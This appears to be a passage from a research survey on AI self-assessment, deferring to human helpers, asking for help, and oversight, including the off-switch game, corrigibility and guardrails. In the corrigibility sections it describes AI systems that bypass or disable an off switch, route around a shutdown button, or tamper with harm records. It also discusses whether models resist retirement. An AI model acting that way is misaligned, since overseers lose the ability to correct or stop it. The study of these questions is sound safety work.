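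A further experiment penalised overconfidence by offering a model nine tasks in turn. The model earned $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure, and saw its earlier results. The experimenters chose the tasks so that it could solve half of them. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per offer. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as often as before and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the offers. Its profits rose even though it became no better at telling which tasks it could solve, because being more selective helps a model that already has some of this ability.

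All the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates, so their losses came from errors in those estimates. Even after failing half the time, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

On longer programming jobs, the models gave a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the work progressed. Their confidence rose quickly on jobs they went on to complete, and then rose slowly on jobs they went on to fail. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better after finishing than at the first step. Models that reason at length did no better than the others.

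*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models on tasks that combine two fields of knowledge. The models' predicted success rates averaged more than 73%, but every model's actual rate was below 54%. Another experiment counted how often each model went ahead alone and failed in fields where it was relatively weak.

| What the model received | Failures in weak fields |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 60.0% |
| Its own test scores by field | 60.5% |
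| The scores and advice on using them | 51.4% |
| An outside program that enforced the scores | 14.3% |

Telling a model where it was weak changed nothing, and adding advice helped only a little. Wang concludes that models fail to act on what they know about themselves. The large drop in the last row is less informative than it looks, because the outside program took tasks away from the model and Wang didn't count those tasks as failures. When a helper that was right about half the time took them over, the overall success rate rose from 37.3% to 47.5%. The benchmark's main measure of overconfidence, the "MIRROR gap", is also unsuitable, because it is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it doesn't. The gap can't be negative, and neither accuracy figure measures confidence.

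*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2025 or earlier with 36 people. The lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition and by 50.6% on self-awareness. But the self-awareness comparison used only two tasks, because the researchers had dropped two others that don't suit people. For one of the remaining tasks, recognising one's own writing, they fixed the human score at 100%.

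The other asked the test-taker to answer a difficult question and then to judge separately whether they knew how to solve it. The score is the share of questions on which this judgement matched the result. A model that gets 10% of the questions right and always says it doesn't know would score 90%, even if it couldn't tell which questions it could answer. Barkan and colleagues cite a comparison by Trent Cash and others, mostly on trivia, in which models separated their right answers from wrong ones about as well as people did, or better. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that people know their limits better than models do.

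### Training a model to judge its own competence

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, asking models to assess themselves didn't produce reliable judgements, but training did. They let small open models try each question several times, then rewarded them for correctly choosing, before answering, whether to solve a question or pass it on. They scored the models with macro F1, which averages how well a model does on each of the two choices, so a model that attempts everything gets no credit for passing questions on. In mathematics, the score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 0.51 to 0.80, and unlike the crudest training method, this one didn't reduce the model's ability to solve problems.

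The skill carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Training on mathematics or science also improved judgements on 722 programming problems, from 0.36 to at best 0.64 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 0.41 to 0.63 for the larger one. On a new set of mathematics problems, the larger model attempted 90.7% of the easiest and 5.8% of the hardest. Transfer from mathematics to science was weaker, with the larger model scoring 0.51, compared with 0.64 after training on science.

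To check that the models hadn't just learned which questions are hard in general, Yang and colleagues tested an unrelated model, OLMoE, on the same programming problems. After they accounted for OLMoE's results, the trained models' decisions had a partial correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success. When they accounted for the trained models' own results instead, the partial correlation with OLMoE's success was only 0.04 to 0.09. The models had therefore learned something specific to themselves. This might not be privileged access, though, because the training revealed which questions each model had solved, and another model given the same records might have learned to predict that model's success equally well.

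### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

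The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate". It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model either answered wrongly or declined to answer. The system that withheld 230 of its 1,000 answers gave 720 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so its hallucination rate is 50 out of 280, or 18%. Its selective risk, the share of the answers it gave that were wrong, is 50 out of 770, or 6.5%.

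A model with a lower rate can still give less reliable answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on five of the other ten. Another answers only 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on eight of the other 80. The first has a rate of 50% and the second 10%, yet only 5% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 29% of the second's. The rate describes how a model behaves when it lacks an answer, so a user also needs to know how often it answers correctly.

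### Which failures could training remove?

None of these tests includes a question built from the model's own code, so diagonal arguments don't explain the errors. Chance explains some of them. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, and its confidence on each task equals its true success rate. Its AUROC, a measure of discrimination, is 0.70, so a score well below 1 can be the best possible. In Ackerman's games, models changed their earlier answer on nearly 30% of the questions they kept, so no signal could have predicted the earlier results perfectly.

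Missing information also limits what a model can tell about itself. If it has learned a false date from many sources, its internal state may be the same as for a true date, and then introspection can't reveal the mistake. Computing time may also matter. A model that estimates in a few words its chances of completing a long programming job does far less computation than the job requires, and in general there is no shortcut for finding out how a long calculation will end. This could explain why early estimates are poor, but not why some models become more overconfident as they work.

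None of these limits forces a model to be overconfident on average. Even a model that couldn't tell one task from another could avoid overconfidence by always stating its usual success rate. The models in Barkan's study had just seen that rate in their own results, but none fully corrected its estimates.

Differences between comparable models also point to training as a cause. If one model avoids a failure, no general theorem makes that failure inevitable for a similar model on the same questions. The range of guessing rates, from 4% to 59%, fits this explanation because developers can train a model to abstain more or less readily, and scores that reward guessing give them a reason to make it abstain less. But a model can also lower its guessing rate by withholding answers it knows, so these differences reflect readiness to guess more than self-knowledge. The improvement that Yang and colleagues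 achieved is stronger evidence that training can improve self-assessment, because their score also penalises a model for passing on questions it could have solved.

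## Asking for help: what can be guaranteed

Even a system that knew its exact chance of being right on every question would also need to know how likely the helper is to be right before it could decide when to defer. If a system is 70% likely to be right about a diagnosis, and the doctor who would take over gets 60% of such cases right, the system should answer. If the doctor gets 95% right, even a system that is 90% likely to be right should defer, unless asking does more than a twentieth as much harm as an error.

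In general, let $p$ be the system's chance of being right on a question, $q$ the helper's chance on the same question, and $c$ the cost of asking, as a fraction of the cost of an error. Answering has an expected loss of $1-p$ and deferring one of $1-q+c$, so the system should defer when

$$q-c>p.$$

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, named this problem "learning to defer". They showed that abstaining for a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule, is the special case in which the helper's expected loss is the same for every input. A real helper's expected loss varies. In their example, a model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer, but no one could tell this from the doctor's average accuracy.

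### Learning who is better at what

To estimate $q$, a system needs records of the helper's decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model on questions labelled with both the right answer and the expert's answer. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers and count it as right whenever the expert was right. If answer $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, an ideal model gives it a score of $p_i/(1+q)$ and gives "defer" a score of $q/(1+q)$, so picking the highest score amounts to comparing the largest $p_i$ with $q$. For the 70% system and the 60% doctor, the scores are 0.44 and 0.375, so the model answers.

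One could instead train one model to answer and another to predict the expert's accuracy, then defer when the expert seems more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the models are simple. Suppose the expert is perfect on one large group of cases, and the answering model is too simple to learn both that group and a smaller one. Trained alone, the model is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. Training it together with the rule for deferring can let it specialise in the smaller group and leave the large one to the expert.

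When answers are yes or no, the choice between a system and an expert matters only where they disagree, because if they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Clivio, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts*, therefore train a classifier to predict who is right where the two disagree. They used it to choose between a statistical method and simulated experts in deciding which of two variables causes the other. The experts were stronger in some fields than in others. The combination did better than either the expert or the statistical method alone.

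A record of one doctor's decisions may mislead once a colleague takes over. Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people, since people's judgements share some trends. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is one of the later works on helpers who vary.

A system can also ask for a single fact and still make the decision itself. The fact is worth asking for only if it could change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) gives the example of an agent that plans a blend of ingredients from records with two wrong prices. Correcting either price lowers the best possible profit, but only the maltose price changes the best blend. The agent therefore loses about 9% of profit if it doesn't ask about maltose, and nothing if it doesn't ask about glucose syrup.

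### When one mistake is fatal

Learning from recorded mistakes works only if the mistakes are tolerable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must avoid irreparable harm while it is still learning. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff of an action is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all $T$ rounds is the product of these payoffs, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

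Let $x_t$ be the situation in round $t$, $y_t$ the agent's action, $\pi^m(x_t)$ the mentor's action and $\mu_t$ the payoff. The agent's regret is how much likelier the mentor would be to avoid catastrophe:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Here the total loss must approach zero, whereas most of learning theory requires this only of the average loss per round. The agent also never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor, and it needs some way to apply her advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that when the agent faces a situation $x$, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation $x'$ is almost as safe as doing what she would do in $x$.

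$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Even then, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, with the risk highest in the middle of the section. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections. If $L$ is 1, about one wrong guess in 40,000 causes a catastrophe, but the agent makes some 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than one in 50,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

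The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy is one it could learn in the absence of danger. The policy must belong to a known set. If that set has a finite VC dimension, the guarantee also requires that no small range of situations comes up too often. If it has a finite Littlestone dimension (the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner), an adversary may choose the situations. The agent assigns weights to the candidate policies and updates those weights by occasionally asking for help at random. It also asks whenever the situation is too unlike those it already has advice about, which limits the harm from the rare mistakes that remain as it learns. As $T$ grows, the expected regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both approach zero.

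A longer job can carry a smaller total risk because an agent with more rounds ahead of it uses a stricter definition of "familiar" from the start, and so asks for help more often in total. The risk doesn't fall as any given job goes on.

### Act if the situation is familiar, otherwise ask

An agent usually has to achieve something as well as avoid disaster. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) begin *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither can't know which is which, and it can't reverse the outcome after trying one.

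Some earlier work avoided this problem by comparing an agent with the best it could still do from its current position. An agent in Hell then counts as perfect, since nothing it does there matters. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and acts independently, so an agent in Hell has almost the largest possible regret if the mentor is in Heaven.

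1. A learning method that works well when mistakes are recoverable proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its record for the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action.
3. If that situation is close enough, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks and copies the mentor.

Familiarity here depends on the action as well as the situation, so a self-driving car with records of its mentor braking at a hundred similar junctions still has to ask for help before it accelerates at one.

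The agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero. The proof treats leaving the mentor's usual range of situations as a kind of catastrophe. If the agent avoids all such catastrophes nearly as well as the mentor does, it ends up in similar situations and so gets similar rewards.

The bound on the share of rounds in which the system asks for help can shrink extremely slowly. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, it shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ rounds. After a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the bound is 3% for one number, 53% for ten and 93% for a hundred. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from a set of recorded examples could improve this considerably.

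The agent must also measure similarity perfectly. If a spot on an X-ray becomes much more dangerous once it is wider than 3 mm, the measure must place a 3 mm spot far from a 3.1 mm one, although the images look almost the same. Without local generalization, the guarantee fails even for simple policies and well-spread situations. Plaut and colleagues liken the requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and Fang's theorems rule out a single detector that works for every source of inputs. The guarantee therefore assumes that the agent can already do much of the work of recognising where its competence ends.

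### Stopping part-way through a task

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies when an agent should stop if it learned from an expert in one environment but must work in another, where the same actions have different effects. The agent has full recordings of the expert in the old environment, but its recordings from the new one lack the expert's actions. For example, dashcam footage from another city shows where good drivers went but not how they steered. The agent should rarely stop in the old environment, and in the new one it should do nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

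The SeqRejectron method extends Rejectron to sequences of actions. It keeps every policy that matches the expert's recorded actions, then picks one to follow and a few others as validators. The agent stops as soon as any validator would act differently.

A few validators are enough, however long the task is. If ten validators and one other policy are drawn at random from the same pool, then by symmetry the chance that the other policy disagrees with the agent before any validator does is at most one in eleven. The minimax theorem extends this bound to every policy in the pool, including the expert's own. So before a validator stops it, the agent seldom departs from what the expert would do.

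Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version in which the expert took over when the agent stopped. The table shows what share of the gap between the unaided agent and the expert this handover closed.

| New environment | Gap closed | Episodes stopped in the old environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber, harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway, harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
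| Space Invaders, harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker with 40% of its motor torque | 51% | 1.6% |

The pendulum was the only case in which choosing the validators by the theory's method was clearly better than choosing them at random. When the experimenters gave the walker a single shove at the start, its later positions resembled ones from training, and the stopping rule closed none of the gap. In Space Invaders, with a different version of the expert, a late handover was worse than no handover.

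The theory requires recordings of an expert in the new environment, and these recordings may not exist before anyone uses the system there. Its limit on how often the agent stops applies only in the old environment, so after a large change the agent might stop in nearly every episode.

### Asking when the worst plausible case looks bad

An agent that can reason about how the world might work does not need a measure of similarity. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent that assigns a probability to each of many models of its environment. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$, then judges each plan by the selected model in which that plan does worst. Suppose the agent has three models and two routes to choose from, with rewards between 0 and 1.

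| Model | Probability | Shortcut | Main road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 37% | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 3% | 0.9 | 0 |

If $\beta$ is 95%, the agent considers models A and B and prefers the main road, which is worth 0.5 at worst. If $\beta$ is 98%, it must also consider C. Both routes are then worth 0 at worst, and the agent asks its mentor.

The agent sometimes asks for help in less desperate cases too. It picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. It asks for help if the mentor's score exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. If the mentor would get 0.8, the agent's worst case is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks with a probability of 15%.

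In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help approaches zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent comes to choose heads more than half the time.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor is the one acting. The result holds for any event that a program within the agent's computing limits can recognise, and nobody has to define the event for the agent.

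1. Among the agent's models is one that matches the true world until $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero.
2. As long as $E$ has not happened, this model fits the evidence exactly as well as the true one, so evidence can't rule it out.
3. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps considering this model, and any action that causes $E$ is worth 0 at worst.
4. The agent then chooses another action or asks.

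The probability that this protection ever fails is at most $(1-\beta)/w_E$, where $w_E$ is the model's initial probability. If $w_E$ is one in a million, keeping this bound to 1% requires $\beta$ to be at least 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the true model's probability, which would allow a lower $\beta$. The theorem covers good events as well as disasters, so the same caution could stop the agent from being the first to do something useful.

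All of this assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. That assumption is fairly safe if the set contains every computable model, but then the agent is impossible to run. The performance results also don't give a time by which the agent will match its mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a stronger result for a related agent, showing that its total regret relative to its best mentor grows more slowly than time. The paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

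### What the mentor must be able to do

A guarantee of low regret ensures only that an agent does about as well as its mentor, so it doesn't rule out a catastrophe if she is likely to cause one eventually. Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding a high-stakes application if no available mentor is nearly always safe. The mentor must be good at avoiding the failure in question, but she needn't be the best at the task. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) recommends a pilot as the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

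Whether the mentor acts or only watches also matters. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. When their agent asks for help, the mentor acts in its place, so the mentor only has to behave safely. A supervisor who watches the agent and must step in before it goes wrong has to recognise the danger in advance.

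Finally, the guarantees for agents that ask for help account for the number of questions but assume that a mentor answers each one immediately. In learning to defer, a slow or busy helper can at least be modelled as a higher cost $c$. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn caution without a mentor, from harm that falls short of catastrophe, as people become more careful with food after food poisoning. Their model does not cover this.

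## What follows for oversight that relies on the system to defer

An agent that asks for help must also accept the answer, even if the answer is to stop. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modelled the choice of whether to defer as a game between a robot and a person. The robot wants only what is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much good or harm a possible action would do her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once covers every way of bypassing her, including disabling the off switch.

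### Why an unsure robot waits

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human overseer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching the system off is worth 0. If the system acts at once, the average value is $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$. If it waits for her decision, and she knows the action's value and chooses sensibly, she allows the action only when it is good, so the average value is $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$.

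In general, let $U$ be the action's value to her. If she always chooses correctly, waiting beats the robot's next best option by

$$\Delta=\min\big\{E[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\;E[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}.$$

The first term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, here 6. The second is the harm it would risk by acting at once, here 4. Neither can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to bypass the human, and it has a reason to wait if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

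But the robot calculates this gain from its own beliefs. If it wrongly puts the first probability at 0.999, it values acting at 9.98 and waiting at 9.99, a gain of 0.01. If waiting lowers the payoff by 0.05, perhaps because she takes time to reply, the robot acts. Its overconfidence that the action is safe has also removed its reason to let anyone stop it. With the correct probability, waiting would have been worth 3.95 more than acting, even with the 0.05 deducted.

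The person can be wrong too. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. If a person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whatever the action's value, the robot in the numerical example should wait only if it puts the probability that the action is good below 90%. Learning to defer also compares the system's chance of being right with the person's.

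When the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C),$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action of value $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she pressed the switch at random, as lightning might. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

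Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. An agent that relies on this incentive therefore needs to be neither overconfident nor underconfident.

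### A sign error in the goal

Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it reliably cooperates with people who correct it, even though its goals aren't yet quite right, according to *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The off-switch game appears to produce such an agent from uncertainty alone. Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this depends on the rest of the agent's program being correct.

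In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the person knows. Both preferences are equally likely. In one system out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system values the risky action at 2 or 54. A system with this error is still unsure which preference she has, but it values the risky action above the safe one either way, so her advice can't change its choice. Neither can an instruction to shut down, because the system values shutting down at 0.

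The faulty system loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other 95% of games earn at most 2 each, which is too little to make up for this. Carey then considers several repairs.

- The designers could hard-code the system to obey the shutdown instruction. The person can then recommend the safe action and shut down any system that starts on the risky one, for an average result of 0.9. This fails if a faulty system can find a route around the button.
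- They could pay the system a large reward for shutting down. Correctly built systems then shut down too, and do nothing useful.
- They could make shutdown worth exactly what the system expects from continuing. It then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button costs a little, but avoids the button if doing so brings even a small benefit.

The off-switch game theorem still holds, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of wrong models to future work. But people need an off switch most when some other part of the system has failed. Carey therefore argues that obedience to shutdown should depend on one small module that people can verify, rather than on the system's entire goal and all its initial beliefs.

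### What happens when the system has learned enough

Yudkowsky raised a different objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. A system that defers because people know more about its goal has a reason to learn what they know. Once it has learned everything it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this as a dispute between Yudkowsky's organisation (MIRI) and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley (CHAI). Its example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is.

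Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem. In their game, the robot can learn about the action's value only from whether the person presses the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn the action's value and then decide whether to act. In the numerical example, a robot that could find out her preferences by watching her would also expect a value of 6. If watching her didn't reduce that value and waiting for her decision reduced it by 0.05, the robot would prefer to bypass her.

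A system can learn what people want only if their real preferences are among the possibilities it considers. Otherwise, a defender of the approach can't argue that the system will do what people want and so needs no correction. The paperclip AI considers only colours, so more evidence makes it surer of the colour but never makes it doubt whether to make paperclips. Carey's sign error is the same kind of failure, since in both cases the system is uncertain about one thing and wrongly certain about another.

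Even when the right goal is on the list, people's behaviour may not show which one it is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a system can infer from one action by a person who ignores the system's presence when she chooses. Suppose only one action is best under goal A, while that action and another are tied for best under goal B. If the system starts with a 50% probability for each goal and sees her take the shared action, it can raise its probability for A only to 67%, even if she never makes mistakes, because someone with goal B would take the same action half the time.

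Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* instead calls for an agent that reasons about itself as its programmers do, as an incomplete system that may contain errors and that others are right to want to correct. Such an agent would ask before doing anything drastic or strange, even when its own calculations strongly favoured the action. Dawid saw a similar difficulty for a forecaster who treats his own probabilities as tentative.

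These objections are strongest against an agent that calculates the value of every option and picks the highest. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody needs to build AIs with long-term goals that would remain safe under extreme optimisation. In an interview with Wilbin, Max Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, because a second goal, such as curing cancer, would give it reasons to resist correction. Designers would still have to instil that single goal without an error like the one Carey describes.

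Arbital also predicts that an AI will by default want to prevent its shutdown once it understands that being shut down would stop it from acting. A sceptic in the discussion of *Why corrigibility is hard and important* points out that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, seems to understand what shutdown means, and asks whether anyone expects it to hack into Anthropic to avoid retirement. The example counts against the idea that this understanding is enough to cause resistance, but it is weaker evidence about systems that pursue distant goals more single-mindedly.

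### A guardrail that assumes the worst plausible theory

Oversight could rely on a second system instead of the agent's willingness to defer. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that estimates each action's risk of harm and rejects the action if that risk could be too high. They compare it to a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of which is right, but nobody knows which. If even the most worried member puts the risk below 1%, the true risk is below 1%.

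Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the guardrail considers only the more plausible theories. It ranks all the theories by their probability given the data so far, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it.

| Theory | Probability | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

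If $\alpha$ is 10%, the guardrail keeps A and B and bounds the risk at 2%. If $\alpha$ is 4%, it also keeps C, and the bound rises to 40%. If the maximum acceptable risk is 3%, the guardrail allows the action in the first case and rejects it in the second. A guardrail that averaged the three risks would get 2.6% and allow the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true risk never exceeds the guardrail's bound.

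1. Let $W$ be 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory. As data arrive, the expected value of $W$ never rises.
2. $W$ therefore behaves like a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If its chance of ever growing by a factor of $1/\delta$ were more than $\delta$, an investor could buy it at the start, sell after such a rise, and expect a profit.
3. So with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's probability always stays above $\alpha$, and the guardrail keeps it.

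The proof allows the source of the data to change over time, but a strong guarantee makes the guardrail very cautious. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, $\alpha$ has to be below one in a hundred million. Almost any theory that predicts disaster can then block an action. When all the data come independently from one fixed source, the guardrail can eventually rely on a single theory, the one with the highest product of probability and predicted risk, but the theorem doesn't specify when this becomes safe.

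The guarantee also assumes that the true theory is on the list, that someone has specified harm, and that the guardrail can calculate its probabilities exactly. The specification may be in ordinary language, if the guardrail treats the ambiguities as further uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues consider an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. The theories "harm happened" and "harm appears in the record" predict the same data as long as the record is accurate, so a cautious enough guardrail keeps both in consideration. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block even the first attempt to tamper.

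One experiment tested guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers and up to 25 pulls per game. A payout above a certain size made the machine explode and ended the game, so profit conflicted with safety. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every pull, so the player earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, explosions were common. At intermediate values, the method did about as well as averaging the theories' risks. Even a guardrail given the true risks allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per pull, because 25 pulls at that risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

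Practical use would require fast approximations, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the errors in them. A guardrail that is confidently wrong about harm fails in the same way as an overconfident agent, though a separate system may make different mistakes.

### Four ways to decide what a person reviews

When a program can check an answer, no person has to review it. To choose which other answers to review, people can rely on the system's own judgement, set fixed rules for certain types of action, pick cases at random, or train another program to predict where the system fails.

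| What triggers review | What it misses | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own judgement | Errors that it can't notice or is confident about | Rises with the system's doubts |
| Fixed rules by type of action | Dangers that nobody listed | Every case of the type, easy or hard |
| Random audits | Rare errors, and harm done before the audit | Any share one chooses, mostly on good work |
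| An outside predictor | Failures unlike those in its records | Labelling the records, then the flagged cases |

In the example with 1,000 questions, a reviewer who checks the 230 flagged answers finds 150 errors, while one who checks 230 answers at random finds about 46. Relying on the system's judgement makes much better use of her time, but she will miss the 50 errors it didn't flag. If she also checks a random 77 of the 770 unflagged answers, she can expect to find five errors, and from that she can estimate how many the system is missing.

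Random audits don't rely on the system to judge its own competence or on the designers to predict its errors, but they are inefficient at finding rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that happens once in 10,000 cases, reviewers must check about 30,000 cases. They must also be able to recognise the error when they see it. Even then, an audit a week later can't reverse a payment or restore a deleted file.

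Fixed rules can stop an action before it happens. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry records that Anthropic's programming agent needs permission by default to run shell commands, edit files, or read files outside the folder where it started. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine in general whether a command is harmful, but a program can easily detect that the agent is about to run a command. The user therefore has to approve many harmless commands. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would take less time. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of the actions of agents built on its models appeared irreversible. An organisation whose agents take a million actions a day would still have 8,000 to review, which is about 267 hours of work a day at two minutes each.

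An outside predictor learns from labelled records of the system's successes and failures, and random audits are a good source of these. The predictor has no access to the system's internal signals, but this may not matter much, because the evidence that language models have useful privileged access is limited. It can answer a diagonal question built from the system's verdict, though someone could build another from the predictor's own verdict. Distribution shift is a more practical problem, because past failures may be a poor guide to a new kind of task. Updates to the system also make some of the records out of date.

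The reviewers limit all four methods. If they are tired, or approve requests without reading them, sending them more cases won't catch more errors.

### Two checks can miss the same mistakes

Organisations often combine checks in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they have the same blind spot, they can miss the same 10%, and the second check adds nothing. In general, with a correlation of $\rho$ between their misses, the share that both miss is

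$$0.1\times0.1+\rho\times0.1\times0.9=0.01+0.09\rho.$$

A correlation of one half gives 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent checks.

Adding more checks doesn't help with errors that none of them can detect. Suppose no check can detect 5% of errors, and each check independently misses about 5.3% of the rest, so it misses 10% overall. Two checks together miss 5.3% of all errors, three miss just over 5%, and adding more never brings the share below 5%.

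Systems that learned from the same data are likely to share errors, as the eight networks trained on small photographs did. A language model that reviews another copy of itself may accept a false date that both learned from the same sources. One can estimate the overlap by planting known errors and counting how many get past both checks, but only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

Anthropic's study of agents faces this risk because the company used Claude to classify what Claude-based agents were doing, and privacy rules prevented its researchers from inspecting most of the data. In the cases they checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. The hand checks made this correction possible because they didn't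 depend on Claude's judgement.

### When a system has reason to misreport

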